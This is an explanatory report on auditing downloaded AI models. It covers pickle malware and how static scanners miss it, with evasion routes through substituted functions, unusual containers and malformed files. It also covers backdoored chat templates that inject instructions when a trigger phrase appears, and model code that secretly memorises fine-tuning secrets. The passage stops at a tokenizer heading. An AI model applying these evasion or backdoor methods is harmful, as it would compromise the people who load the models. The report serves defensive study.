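# Auditing downloaded AI models: what code review, sandboxing, decoder replacement and retraining can and cannot catch

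## What does a downloaded model contain, and which parts of it can act?

Auditing a downloaded AI model means finding out whether a model that someone else trained and published will harm the person who runs it. Few people train the models they use, because training a large one takes more money and computing power than most organisations have. Developers instead download a finished model from a model hub, a public site where anyone can publish and download models. The largest hub belongs to the company Hugging Face, which says it hosts more than 3 million models.

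A downloaded model, or model artefact, includes weights, settings, a tokenizer, a chat template and any accompanying code. In a February 2026 account of its work on detecting tampered models, Microsoft describes a language model as weights, which are large tables of numbers, plus the code that turns those numbers into answers, and warns that an attacker can tamper with either. Tampered code is ordinary malware, which does harm when the computer runs it. A model with tampered weights has learned to misbehave under some condition and behaves normally otherwise, though the weights contain no program in the usual sense. Security engineers have much more experience with malicious code than with malicious weights.

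### The files and what reads them

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, often billions of them. They are useless without an architecture, which specifies how many layers the model has and what arithmetic each layer does. Saving a model writes the weights and a description of the architecture to disk, and software called a loader reads them back and rebuilds the model in memory. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a guide to the company's Transformers library, describes this in three steps. The library builds a model of the right shape with random weights, reads the trained weights from disk, and replaces the random weights with the trained ones.

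One user's upload on Hugging Face illustrates a typical model folder. It has 18 files, including a licence, a readme, several weight files, an index showing which weight file holds each layer, and a 331-line chat template. Hugging Face documents the purpose of the standard files. A file's purpose largely determines which software reads it and whether reading it can run code.

| Part | What it holds | What reads it, and when | Can it run code? |
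|---|---|---|---|
| Model settings (config.json) | Number of layers, vocabulary size, other dimensions | The loader, at the start of loading | No, though the loader picks the model class from it |
| Weights in safetensors | Named arrays of numbers and a short description | The loader; the model then computes with the numbers at every call | No |
| Weights in pickle (.bin, .pt, .pth, .ckpt) | The same numbers, as Python objects | Python's unpickling routine, during loading | Yes, on opening |
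| Generation settings | Sampling rules, start and stop tokens | The text-generation code, at every call | No |
| Tokenizer files | Vocabulary, special tokens, maximum input length | The tokenizer, on every input and output | No, unless the tokenizer comes with its own code |
| Chat template | A small program that formats conversations | A template engine, at every chat call | Yes, within the template language |
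| Python modules | Custom model code | The Python interpreter, at loading and in use | Yes, with the user's own privileges |

The chat template is a program, though many users take it for a setting. A chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments into which the tokenizer cuts text. The template turns a conversation, including system instructions, user messages and replies, into one such sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which come from the same original model but need different marks around a user's message and perform far worse with the wrong ones. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a templating language with conditions, loops and string operations. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes them as executable programs that run at every call, before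 the user's words reach the model.

GGUF, a common format for quantized models (copies with the weights rounded to save memory), stores the template in the same binary file as the weights and tokenizer settings. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, in about 180,000 repositories, with 3,130 distinct templates among them.

Python modules can do more than any other file in the folder. The Transformers library runs them only if the user enables the trust_remote_code option. Hugging Face advises pinning the download to a specific revision so that the code cannot change later.

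Many artefacts also build on someone else's model. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, usually gets further training on conversations before anyone chats with it. People call both this extra training and the resulting model a fine-tune. A LoRA adapter is a small add-on set of weights that changes a model's behaviour and can be published separately. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists malicious adapters among the supply-chain risks, since an adapter can change behaviour without changing the base weights. Even careful verification of the base model therefore doesn't cover an adapter added to it.

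### Who the attacker might be

The most obvious potential attacker is the model's publisher. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) assumes an attacker who can upload to a public hub, knows the limits of the hub's scanners and can test a file against them before publishing. This attacker doesn't need access to the victim's machine, because the victim loads or runs the model. The payload, which is the harmful action that malicious code or a backdoor carries out, then runs with the privileges of the victim's process.

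Such a publisher need not have trained anything. Companies that release open models typically publish the full-precision weights and leave volunteers to make the smaller GGUF copies that people run. Fogel and colleagues describe an attacker who exploits this by taking a legitimate GGUF file, replacing its template and uploading the result, without touching the weights, the training data or the victim's servers. Users then take high download counts as evidence of safety. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, 2026) adds attackers who present a malicious upload as a fine-tune or quantized copy of a trusted model, or who pose as the trusted organisation.

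An attacker who takes over a publisher's account is in an even better position, because the malicious file arrives under a name that users have good reason to trust. According to Hugging Face's *Sharing*, publishing requires an account and an access token, which the software caches locally by default. A thief who copies a token with write permission can publish as its owner. Repositories keep a version history, so a user who has pinned the download to an earlier revision is safe from a later takeover, though not from a publisher who was hostile from the start.

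An attacker could also change an honest publisher's file before it reaches the user. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) examined how people located and downloaded models from the Caffe Model Zoo, then one of the most popular sources, and found that the process often gave an attacker a chance to substitute another model.

Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models that had appeared on three hubs between late March and early May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones. All 41 were among the 105,000 models from Hugging Face, a rate of roughly one in 2,600. One of them, which gave its author remote control of the victim's machine, had been up for three days and downloaded 108 times by the time they detected it. The count is a minimum and covers only malicious code, because Ali and Case watched for harmful requests to the operating system, and a model with bad behaviour in its weights need not make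 any.

Ordinary practice does little to stop these attackers. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in Communications of the ACM, lists nine basic steps for bringing a hub model into a product, from choosing a repository to deployment. The steps include checks for compatibility, accuracy and speed, but no security check, which the article recommends adding.

### Channels, decoders and substrates

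Malicious pickle files, hidden instructions in weights and poisoned templates each have a separate research literature, and it is hard to tell from any one of them which defences also work against the other threats. *Channel, Decoder, Substrate*, a note dated 1 May 2026, proposes a common vocabulary. It is one author's framework, published on a personal site, and the field has not adopted it as a standard, but the way it divides the problem is useful.

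A channel is a place in an artefact or an input that can carry information its reader does not expect. To use one, an attacker must be able to encode a payload there without stopping the system from loading, running or passing the defender's checks. An attacker fills an artefact channel, such as the weights or the descriptive fields of a file, before uploading the artefact. A runtime channel, such as a prompt, a retrieved document or a patch of an input image, gets its content while the model is in use.

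A decoder reads a channel and acts on what it finds. The substrate is the environment where the decoder runs: the loader, the software that serves the model, any agent framework around it, and the tools and memory it can use. *Lexicon*, the same author's glossary, calls the substrate's capability "the upper bound on attack capability". For example, a decoder could send private files to a stranger if it runs in an agent with internet access, but it can't send anything from an isolated machine.

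Decoders come in two kinds. An executable decoder is ordinary code, such as a loader, a template engine or a Python module. The standard example is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, because a pickle file can call functions when someone opens it. The file's bytes are the channel, and Python's unpickling routine is the decoder. Every Python installation includes this routine, so the attacker does not have to supply it.

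A learned decoder is a function stored in a model's trained weights. For example, Gu and colleagues trained a detector of US traffic signs to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever the stop sign bore a particular sticker. Hidden behaviour like this, planted in a model to appear only under a chosen condition, is called a backdoor. The condition is the trigger, here the sticker, and the resulting behaviour is the payload, here the misreading.

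In the attack described by Gu and colleagues, the user accepts a model only if its accuracy on a private test set reaches a threshold a\*. The attacker needs a model that reaches a\* but labels every input x with a secret property, P(x) = 1, differently from an honestly trained model. Gu and colleagues tried three stickers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. The three models misread 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stickered stop signs, respectively. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for the honest model. A user who checked only the average might well have accepted all three, though checking each class could have raised doubts about the bomb version, whose accuracy on clean speed-limit signs had dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%. The attack also worked on a photograph from outside the dataset, of a real stop sign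 with a yellow Post-it on it, which the model classified as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

### Data hidden in weights

A channel does nothing without a decoder, and the clearest demonstration is an attack that sounds worse than it is. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) overwrote neurons in an image classifier with pieces of real malware. They fitted 36.9 MB of malware into a 178 MB model with an accuracy loss within 1%. They uploaded some of the altered models to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, and none of the 58 engines used flagged them.

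But loading such a model does not run the malware, because the model only uses it as slightly unusual numbers in its multiplications. Wang and colleagues assume that a separate program, the receiver, is already running on the victim's machine. The receiver extracts the pieces, reassembles them and runs the result. An attacker who has a receiver in place has already broken in by some other means, and the model is then useful as a discreet way to deliver more malware.

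After five years of refinement, hidden code still depends on a separate routine to extract and run it. Wood and Stringer hide data in the order of the rows and columns of a model's weight matrices, without changing any individual number. They reorder the connected matrices to match, so in exact arithmetic the model's output stays the same. A matrix with n distinct rows has n! possible orders, so its row order can encode log₂(n!) bits. For 4,096 rows, that is about 43,000 bits, or 5.4 kilobytes, and a large language model has many such matrices. Wood and Stringer assume that a small routine runs at loading time to read the order and execute the code hidden in it. A pickle file or code in the same folder could provide that routine, but they treat how it gets there as out of scope.

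A defender can also scramble such a channel without finding it. Wang and colleagues note that fine-tuning or compressing a model breaks the malware inside. Wood and Stringer use a random reordering that moves every parameter of a large language model, where earlier methods moved less than two thirds. It prevented extraction for the existing encodings they tried and for their own, with minimal loss of performance. Detection looks less dependable than scrambling. *Channel, Decoder, Substrate* reports that simple statistics on the low-order digits of the weights expose overwritten numbers, but gives no error rates. Such a test would also miss data hidden by reordering the weights, because reordering doesn't change their values.

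### The claim about defences, and its limits

If the decoder is the part that acts, which defences work should depend on the kind of decoder. According to *Channel, Decoder, Substrate*, executable decoders "fall to code audit, sandboxing, and decoder replacement". An auditor can read the code, run it in isolation, or swap it for code that can do less. A learned decoder has no source code to read, and nobody can replace it without retraining the model, so the defender has to study how the model behaves.

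The evidence for this claim is mostly historical. Pickle attacks led to safetensors, a format that cannot run code at loading. In 2024, a flaw that let a chat template run code on the host led developers to confine the template engine. Both cases fit the claim, but they are weak evidence because the author already had them in mind when drawing up the framework. The claim could still be wrong if reviewers and sandboxes miss executable decoders in practice, or if there are more ways to reach a learned decoder than the note accounts for.

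The author acknowledges that the framework is "descriptive, not predictive". It describes the parts of an attack but leaves open which combinations exist or are dangerous, so the claim about which defences will work is better read as a hypothesis. The framework also excludes attacks on the substrate, such as a compromised loader or a malicious dependency in the serving software, which the author assigns to traditional supply-chain security. These attacks can still harm a user whose model is clean.

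The remaining limit is that channel and decoder cannot always be cleanly separated. In the traffic-sign attack, training the model to respond to the sticker created both the trigger and the function that recognises it. Viewed separately, the sticker is ordinary and the weights look ordinary. The author expects only tests of behaviour to succeed in such cases, and points out that existing defences examine the network and not the trigger. The author also concedes that, in these cases, there is no tidy answer to which layer the attacker is attacking.

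Chat templates also blur the line between the two kinds of decoder. A malicious template is executable code that an auditor can read. In the attack that Fogel and colleagues built, the code adds an instruction to the model's input and does nothing to the computer itself. The model then follows the instruction, as it has learned to do. Confining the template engine does not prevent this, because the engine is meant to assemble text. Fogel and colleagues note that systems with the fix for the 2024 flaw remain exposed.

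## What do scanners of model files catch and miss?

Attackers who target model users rely on pickle more than any other executable decoder. Of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face, 19 were plain pickle files, and most of the others used formats that build on pickle. Model hubs defend against such files mainly with static scanners, which inspect a file without running it.

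### How a pickle file runs

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) describes the routine that opens it as a small machine with a stack for holding values and an indexed store for values it will need again. The machine follows the instructions in order until it reaches a stop instruction. Most of the instructions are ordinary. For example, to rebuild a list holding 3 and 5, the machine puts an empty list on the stack, puts the two numbers on top, moves them into the list and stops.

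Two instructions are more powerful. GLOBAL imports a named function from any Python library and puts it on the stack. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back. Splunk's *Paws in the Pickle Jar* points out that both have legitimate uses, because some objects can only be rebuilt with custom code. PyTorch, the most popular library for training models, calls its own function to turn raw bytes back into each array of weights, so banning the two instructions would break ordinary models.

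Pickle doesn't limit which function GLOBAL can name, so a file can name one that runs operating-system commands and supply a command as the argument. REDUCE then executes that command, possibly before the model has finished loading.

Other formats built on pickle have the same problem. Casey and colleagues list Joblib, which is common for smaller statistical models; Dill, which extends pickle; and PyTorch's own format, which is usually a ZIP archive with a pickle file inside. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) traces pickle's dominance to 2018, when PyTorch adopted it for saving models and much of the industry followed.

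### What a scanner checks

A static scanner reads the same instructions without running them. It finds every function that the file would import and compares the names with a list. A denylist (also called a blacklist) contains functions known to be dangerous, such as those that run commands or evaluate text as code. *SafePickle* (2026), which proposes a machine-learning classifier instead, observes that most existing scanners check little besides imports.

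The best-known scanner of this type is PickleScan, an open-source tool that Hugging Face uses. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, applies the same idea to more file formats. Fickling, from the security firm Trail of Bits, instead uses an allowlist of functions considered safe and flags everything else. ModelAudit is a newer open-source scanner that checks for a wider range of suspicious patterns.

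Hugging Face scans uploads with PickleScan, commercial model scanners from JFrog and Protect AI, the antivirus program ClamAV, and VirusTotal, according to *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026). VirusTotal's results were added to the site's file pages in October 2025 (VirusTotal, 2025). The two general malware services, ClamAV and VirusTotal, seem to add little against pickle attacks. When Pradhan and colleagues checked four demonstration files on the site, ClamAV flagged none and VirusTotal flagged one, because a single engine out of 77 had detected it.

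Users also have to know how to read the results. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans files at every commit, but a file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. The hub also displays the imports in pickle files. Liu and colleagues explain that the hub's version of PickleScan has a forbidden list and a safe list, and leaves users to judge any function on neither list. They doubt that this works, because harmless models import unlisted functions so often that users stop looking, and many dangerous functions have harmless-sounding names.

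### The scanners compared on 336 files

In November 2026 Ali and Case published a comparison of scanners on 252 benign and 84 malicious files. The files came from *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). The last row shows that paper's own tool, a restrictive loader, for reference.

| Tool | Malicious files flagged, of 84 | Benign files flagged, of 252 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
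| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 6% |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 6% |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 36% |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 100% |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 | 20% |

ModelScan and PickleScan performed respectably here. ModelScan missed nine files because its list of forbidden functions had gaps, some payloads act only when the model runs, and it stopped reading too early in files with more than one stop instruction. PickleScan missed five. Some of these called functions outside its list or reached a forbidden function through a permitted module, and others had one pickle nested inside another. Both tools raised the same 16 false alarms because they forbid a basic Python function for looking up an object's attributes, which benign models routinely use.

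ModelAudit did better on the malicious files than its row suggests. One of its two misses was a file with no payload that had been mislabelled as malicious. The other called a dangerous function through a third-party wrapper that wasn't on ModelAudit's list. But ModelAudit also flagged more than a third of the benign files. Some contained ordinary tables of weights that matched its pattern for a known vulnerability, and in others it mistook parameter names for dangerous functions.

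Fickling's row is strange, and it probably reflects file handling more than allowlists. Ali and Case report that Fickling could not parse PyTorch's archives and crashed on some instructions. In *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), its developers at Trail of Bits report that it caught 100% of malicious files and passed 99% of clean ones. They built the allowlist from 3,000 pickle files in popular Hugging Face repositories and made the malicious test files by injecting payloads into clean ones. Pradhan and colleagues found that Fickling caught all 3,000 of their malicious models but also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 popular benign ones. These results are hard to reconcile, and anyone considering Fickling would do well to try it first on the kinds of files they load.

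The dataset also calls for some caution because 16 of its 84 "malicious" files do nothing worse than print text. The set therefore contains many demonstrations, which tend to use well-known functions. Ali and Case also developed a competing tool, which runs models and monitors what they do.

The scanners did worse on the 41 malicious models this tool had found on the hub. ModelScan flagged 12 of them (29%), Fickling 33 (80%) and ModelAudit 38 (93%). PickleScan flagged 23 (56%), after catching 94% of the malicious files in the test set. Ali and Case attribute the drop for PickleScan and ModelScan to missing entries for network and utility functions, and to compressed or old-fashioned containers that neither tool can open. ModelAudit never finished scanning the three models it missed.

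### Why most alarms are false

A quarter of the files in the test set are malicious, but malicious models are so rare on a hub that even a modest false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

Ali and Case ran the static scanners on 10,000 models from their hub sample. Together the scanners flagged 565, and manual inspection confirmed 8 of those as malicious. The share of alarms that were real is therefore

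8 / (8 + 557) = 1.4%.

The combined false-positive rate was 5.6% (557 of 9,992 harmless models), slightly lower than the 6% for PickleScan alone on the test set. On that set, 83% of PickleScan's alarms were real. The share was lower in the combined results almost entirely because malicious models were scarce. If PickleScan's test-set rates held on a hub with 8 malicious models in 10,000, it would catch seven or eight of them and wrongly flag about 630 harmless models.

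Half of the alarms would be real if the scanners raised only 8 false alarms on 9,992 harmless models. That is a false-positive rate of 0.08%, about one-seventieth of the rate Ali and Case measured. At the measured rate, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each alarm will need about 47 hours to find eight malicious models.

A flagged model still had about a 1 in 70 chance of being one of the eight, compared with about 1 in 1,250 for a model picked at random from the sample. That justifies a closer look, but a developer who has seen dozens of harmless flags may not bother to take one. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* says that JFrog designed its scanner to reduce false positives, because code in a model file is often harmless.

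The sample is less informative about what a clean result means. The eight confirmed malicious models all came from those that at least one static scanner had flagged, so the 10,000 may contain more.

### Three ways past a scanner

In the most systematic study of evasion, Liu and colleagues tested four scanners: the open-source versions of PickleScan and ModelScan, Hugging Face's own version of PickleScan, and Protect AI's online service. The evasions fall into three classes.

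An attacker can replace a forbidden function with an equivalent one. Many functions in Python's large standard library end up running a command or evaluating text as code, as do functions in the numerical libraries that most machine-learning developers have installed. Liu and colleagues searched the standard library and three of these numerical libraries. A program narrowed thousands of functions down to a few hundred candidates, and a language model, DeepSeek-V3, then wrote and repaired test exploits for them. This yielded 104 exploitable functions, and manual work brought the total to 133. About half allowed an attacker to run arbitrary code, and most of the rest could read or write files. Protect AI's service, the best of the four scanners tested, missed 89% of the 133, and the other three missed nearly all of them. DeepSeek-V3 is old by now, so finding more such functions has presumably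 become easier.

Attackers can also leave the dangerous function as it is and put the pickle file somewhere the scanner doesn't look. Machine-learning libraries accept many kinds of container, to save space and to keep old files working. Joblib alone supports six compression methods. Liu and colleagues traced every route by which five libraries can open a pickle file, and found 22. They tested each route with a payload that every scanner would recognise in a plain file, so any miss had to be due to the container. All four scanners missed the payload in 19 of the 22. Protect AI's service caught it in the other three, though not in every variant.

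At least one attacker has used such a route. PyTorch stopped writing models as tar archives (an old Unix container format) years ago, but it can still read them. In March 2026, about seven months after Liu and colleagues released their study, someone uploaded a malicious model in that format to Hugging Face, and none of the hub's scanners flagged it. This was the remote-control model that Ali and Case found, and they believe it was the first documented use of the route in a real attack. Checking the file size would have helped, because the upload was described as a language model with about 300 MB of weights, but the weight file was only 10.2 kB.

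The remaining class is malformed files, which make the scanner fail but not the loader. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) explains that PickleScan only works if it interprets every file exactly as PyTorch would. But the two programs use different code. For example, PickleScan opens ZIP archives with Python's standard ZIP library, while PyTorch has its own, more tolerant reader. Liu and colleagues looked for errors that stop a scanner but not a loader. They found nine, six of them in the ZIP library, and seven of the nine defeated all four scanners. JFrog also found that PickleScan chose how to read a file by its extension, while PyTorch goes by the contents, and that PickleScan failed on archives with wrong checksums, which PyTorch loads anyway. Sonatype described two more flaws in the handling of ZIP headers.

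A malicious model can get past a scanner simply because it is stored in an unusual format. ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that PickleScan had not flagged, probably because they were compressed in the 7z format instead of ZIP. PyTorch's default loading function couldn't open them either.

An easy partial remedy for malformed files is to treat a failed scan as a bad result. JFrog recommends that organisations immediately remove any model whose scan fails for any reason. This would stop files that crash the scanner, but it would also reject some that are merely damaged. It doesn't help when a scanner overlooks part of a file and still finishes normally.

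### Moving the harmful code out of the file

The attacks in *ShadowPickle*, published in July 2026, put the dangerous function outside the pickle file. Pradhan and colleagues built three versions and injected each into 1,000 popular models. In one version, the pickle calls a little-known package that can run code and is listed on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. In another, it calls a module that the attacker supplies alongside the model. In the third, it calls a standard Python function that scanners classify as safe, but that the attacker's package has already replaced with a malicious one on the victim's machine.

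PickleScan and ModelScan flagged none of the 3,000 malicious models or the 3,000 benign ones. The version with the replaced function was the hardest to detect and got through 63% of tests across five tools, including a restrictive loader and a tool that runs the model. When the team uploaded representative samples to Hugging Face, none of the site's scanners flagged that version, but its PickleScan scanner marked the other two versions as suspicious because their functions were not on its safe list.

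All three attacks have the weakness that the victim must install a package or download an extra file, and two also need the victim to turn off a protection that PyTorch enables by default. An attacker who can persuade someone to install a package hardly needs the pickle file, because the package can run code itself. Pradhan and colleagues reply that model pages often include instructions to install packages, although they found only 31 requirements files (lists of packages to install) among the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories. The experiment does show that a safe function name in a file doesn't guarantee that the code it refers to on the user's computer is safe. An auditor therefore has to check the packages that a model requires as well as its files.

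### What the developers have fixed

PickleScan's maintainers have fixed many of these flaws, usually within months. GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025), an entry in the company's database of software flaws, describes a parsing error that affected PickleScan, ModelScan and Hugging Face's online scanner. PickleScan fixed it in version 0.0.27 in August 2025. JFrog reported its three flaws on 29 June 2025, and version 0.0.31 fixed them on 2 September. Liu and colleagues described another mismatch with PyTorch in August 2025, which lasted until version 1.0.3 in February 2026, according to GitLab's *GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2* (2026). Two weeks later, GitLab's *GHSA-g38g-8gr9-h9xp* (2026) reported that version 1.0.3 still marked files as clean when they used any of at least seven Python standard library modules that can run commands or code directly. Version 1.0.4 added those modules to the list.

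Protect AI upgraded its online scanner after Liu and colleagues reported some of their findings, and paid them $6,000. The company says in *4M Models Scanned* that its PyTorch and pickle scanners now examine the structure of the code and the paths it could take, rather than only matching names. It gives no independent detection rates there.

The libraries that load the files have been slower to change, sometimes deliberately. Keras closed one of the routes in version 3.9.0. The developers of TorchServe, a tool for running PyTorch models on servers, regarded another as an intended feature. Nvidia fixed one of two routes in its NeMo toolkit but postponed fixing the other for a year because it saw no way to do so without making the software unusable. Scanners have to follow every route that a library keeps open, so these decisions leave scanner developers with more containers to support.

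Ali and Case's comparison from November 2026 used PickleScan 1.0.4, which has all of the fixes above, so it shows how far the repairs had got. They tried 15 dangerous functions, including a few that every list contains, and ten loading routes or malformed files.

| Scanner | Dangerous functions detected, of 15 | Loading routes and malformed files detected, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 7 | 2 |
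| PickleScan | 11 | 3 |
| Fickling | 15 | 3 |
| ModelAudit | 14 | 5 |

The scanners' lists have clearly improved, but their handling of containers has not kept up. All four tools missed all five kinds of compressed Joblib file, more than a year after Liu and colleagues described them. ModelScan still missed the parsing error that PickleScan fixed in August 2025.

### Why longer lists don't settle the matter

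Trail of Bits argues that a scanner's list of forbidden functions cannot be complete in practice, because it would have to cover dangerous functions in virtually every Python library. New libraries and versions keep appearing, and an attacker needs only one function that is missing from the list.

Even a complete list would misjudge some models, because many functions are neither safe nor dangerous in themselves. A function that opens a file has the same name whether it reads the model's settings or the user's private keys. Ali and Case make this point about forbidden lists in general, arguing that whether a call does harm depends on its arguments and on what happens when it runs. Benign models constantly use the attribute-lookup function behind the 16 false alarms, but attackers also use it to reach functions that they cannot name directly. A scanner therefore either forbids it and flags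 harmless models, or permits it and leaves attackers a useful tool.

Scanners can also miss functions that are harmless alone but dangerous together. GitLab records a flaw in PickleScan that involved two general-purpose functions, one that finds an object by name and one that calls a method on it. Together they can run a system command. PickleScan's developers dealt with this case in version 0.0.33, but they can't list every harmless function that might become harmful when combined with others.

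Models for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, present the same difficulty even without pickle. They are graphs of built-in operations, some of which read files, write files or use the network. Ali and Case tested four published attacks that misuse these operations. ModelScan raised alarms on two and ModelAudit on all four, but each tool reported the same findings for benign models with the same operations. Ali and Case counted none of these alarms as detections, which seems right, since the alarms could not help a user tell the attacks from the benign models.

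A scanner could also examine the arguments, which helps against simple attacks. But a pickle file can compute its arguments while it runs, by feeding the result of one call into the next. To determine what the last call will receive, the scanner has to work out what all the earlier calls return, which at some point amounts to running the file.

With an allowlist, defenders don't have to predict every attack. Trail of Bits permits only functions that cannot run code, read or change an object's attributes, import anything else or open another pickle. These conditions rule out whole classes of attack, but they assume that nobody has tampered with the permitted functions, as *ShadowPickle* demonstrates. Allowlists also reject legitimate models with unusual needs. JFrog, which sells a scanning service, defends lists of forbidden functions for this reason, arguing that developers who face too many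 blocked models may switch the protection off. Both companies advise people to avoid pickle where they can and use safetensors instead.

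## What can review of the accompanying code, templates and settings catch?

A user who chooses safetensors weights to avoid pickle may still receive Python modules, a chat template, tokenizer files and a settings file in the same folder. Model file scanners mostly ignore these. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) ran ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on repositories with custom Python code, and none found anything in the code that runs when a model loads. Catching a problem in that code depends on someone reading the files or on tools made for source code.

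### Python modules

Publishers include Python code when a model has a component that the Transformers library lacks, such as a new attention mechanism (the part of a language model that relates tokens to each other). Many developers misunderstand trust_remote_code, the option that lets Transformers run this code. In the online discussions that Siddiq and colleagues collected, some assumed it only lets the library read a model's metadata, and others confused it with pinning a revision. Some users never make the choice because programs often hard-code the option to true, as Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz point out in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025).

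Siddiq and colleagues examined 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories and found custom code in 36,697 of them, or 1.7%. The share is much higher among popular language models. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, found that nearly half of the top 60 text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to allow custom code. An organisation that refuses all custom code therefore gives up many models.

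A reviewer looks for code that runs system commands, evaluates text as code, opens network connections, reads files outside the model's folder or downloads more code. This is enough to catch crude malware. In 2026 the security company HiddenLayer exposed a Hugging Face repository that had recorded about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. It contained a program that stole passwords and keys, but victims had to run a script to start it. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes the script as one that should fail a code review, because it ran a program from a disguised web address.

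Automated source-code scanners are a poor substitute for reading the code. Siddiq and colleagues ran four of them on the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL look for insecure programming, while YARA looks for known malware patterns.

| Tool | Repositories flagged, of 36,697 | Most common alert | Share of the tool's alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.7%) | An "assert" statement, a routine check that something is true | 78% |
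| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.6%) | Use of NumPy, a numerical library, with PyTorch | 42% |
| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.2%) | A comparison whose timing could leak a secret | 98% |
| YARA | 2,562 (7.0%) | The signature of a 3D graphics file format | 83% |

Most of these alerts concern sloppy or unusual code and are almost no help in judging whether the publisher is hostile. Semgrep's alerts were the most useful, because a third of them pointed to pickle files and another tenth to text evaluated as code.

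Code can also do harm without doing anything on the reviewer's list. Gao and colleagues show that any Python package can overwrite the variables of other packages in the same program. An attacker can use this to make a model easier to fool, or to disable its defences, without suspicious system calls or unusual network traffic.

### Model code that steals training data

Li and colleagues built an attack of this kind and then tested whether it could be detected. Many organisations fine-tune a downloaded model on private data on an offline machine and assume that the data cannot leave. In the attack, the model's publisher hides extra logic in its code. During fine-tuning, this logic picks out strings that look like secrets, such as access keys and phone numbers, and makes the model memorise them while it learns its intended task. Once the organisation puts the model online, the publisher retrieves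 the secrets by sending it prepared queries.

Li and colleagues planted synthetic secrets in three datasets and fine-tuned a small Llama model on each. When the secrets made up about 0.37% of the tokens, the attacker exactly recovered 98.4% to 100% of them, and the model's score on its intended task fell by less than 3%. The attack has limited capacity, though, and recovery from the same model dropped to about 67% when secrets made up 0.68% of the tokens.

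Bandit, Semgrep, ModelScan and YARA raised no alerts on the attack code. ModelScan's result means little, because it inspects saved model files, not Python source. The other three look for known dangerous functions or patterns, but the attack consists of arithmetic on the model's own data. Li and colleagues then had two language models audit the whole project, Gemini 3 Pro 20 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 10 times. None of the 30 audits identified the poisoning or the data extraction.

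The code looked like ordinary engineering partly because Li and colleagues had modelled its structure on Hugging Face's own libraries. Legitimate training code also does most of the same things, such as storing examples for later use and adjusting gradients (the values that determine how training changes each weight). In the one audit that the study reproduces, the reviewing model rated the strange gradient code a high risk, but only because it might make training fail unnoticed. It attributed both this code and the storage of training examples, which it called "architecturally confusing", to bad design.

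These results apply to routine review. The prompt was to look for security vulnerabilities, risks to data integrity and non-standard code. It did not mention backdoors because Li and colleagues assumed that a victim would have no reason to suspect one. The 30 audits all covered the same project, so they show repeated success for a single disguise. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a person who manually traced how data moves through the code might find the hidden logic.

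### Chat templates

Chat templates are easier to review because they are plain text and rarely longer than a few hundred lines. Fogel and colleagues put a backdoor in them that takes up fewer than ten lines. When a trigger phrase appeared in the user's message, the backdoor cut the average accuracy of 18 models on factual questions from 90% to 15%. It had no measurable effect otherwise. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the poisoned models the team uploaded.

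According to Fogel and colleagues, a backdoored template typically goes through the messages, checks the user's words for a particular phrase, and adds text to the system instructions if it finds that phrase. Legitimate templates may do any of these things, for example to format tool calls, so a reviewer should look for the combination, especially if the added text contains orders or a web address. A scanner with these rules would have flagged both poisoned files in Fogel and colleagues' evaluation, but they concede that an attacker who expects such a scanner can disguise the pattern. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes an attack that avoids the pattern by inserting the attacker's instruction into every input, without checking the user's words. A human reader is more likely than such a scanner to catch this, provided the instruction is in plain language.

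Comparing the template with the one in the original developer's repository is more reliable, because it shows any added lines even if the attacker has disguised what they do. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this. The reviewer needs a trusted original, and the comparison also flags harmless changes, such as a company's own system instructions. Fogel and colleagues think this would cause too many false alarms for the method to work at scale.

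Reviewing templates by hand seems feasible. An auditor with a single model has only one set of differences to read. Even a hub could review all its templates, because many files share the same one. At ten minutes each, reading the 3,130 distinct templates in Hugging Face's GGUF files would take about 520 hours. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the study came out.

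### Tokenizer files

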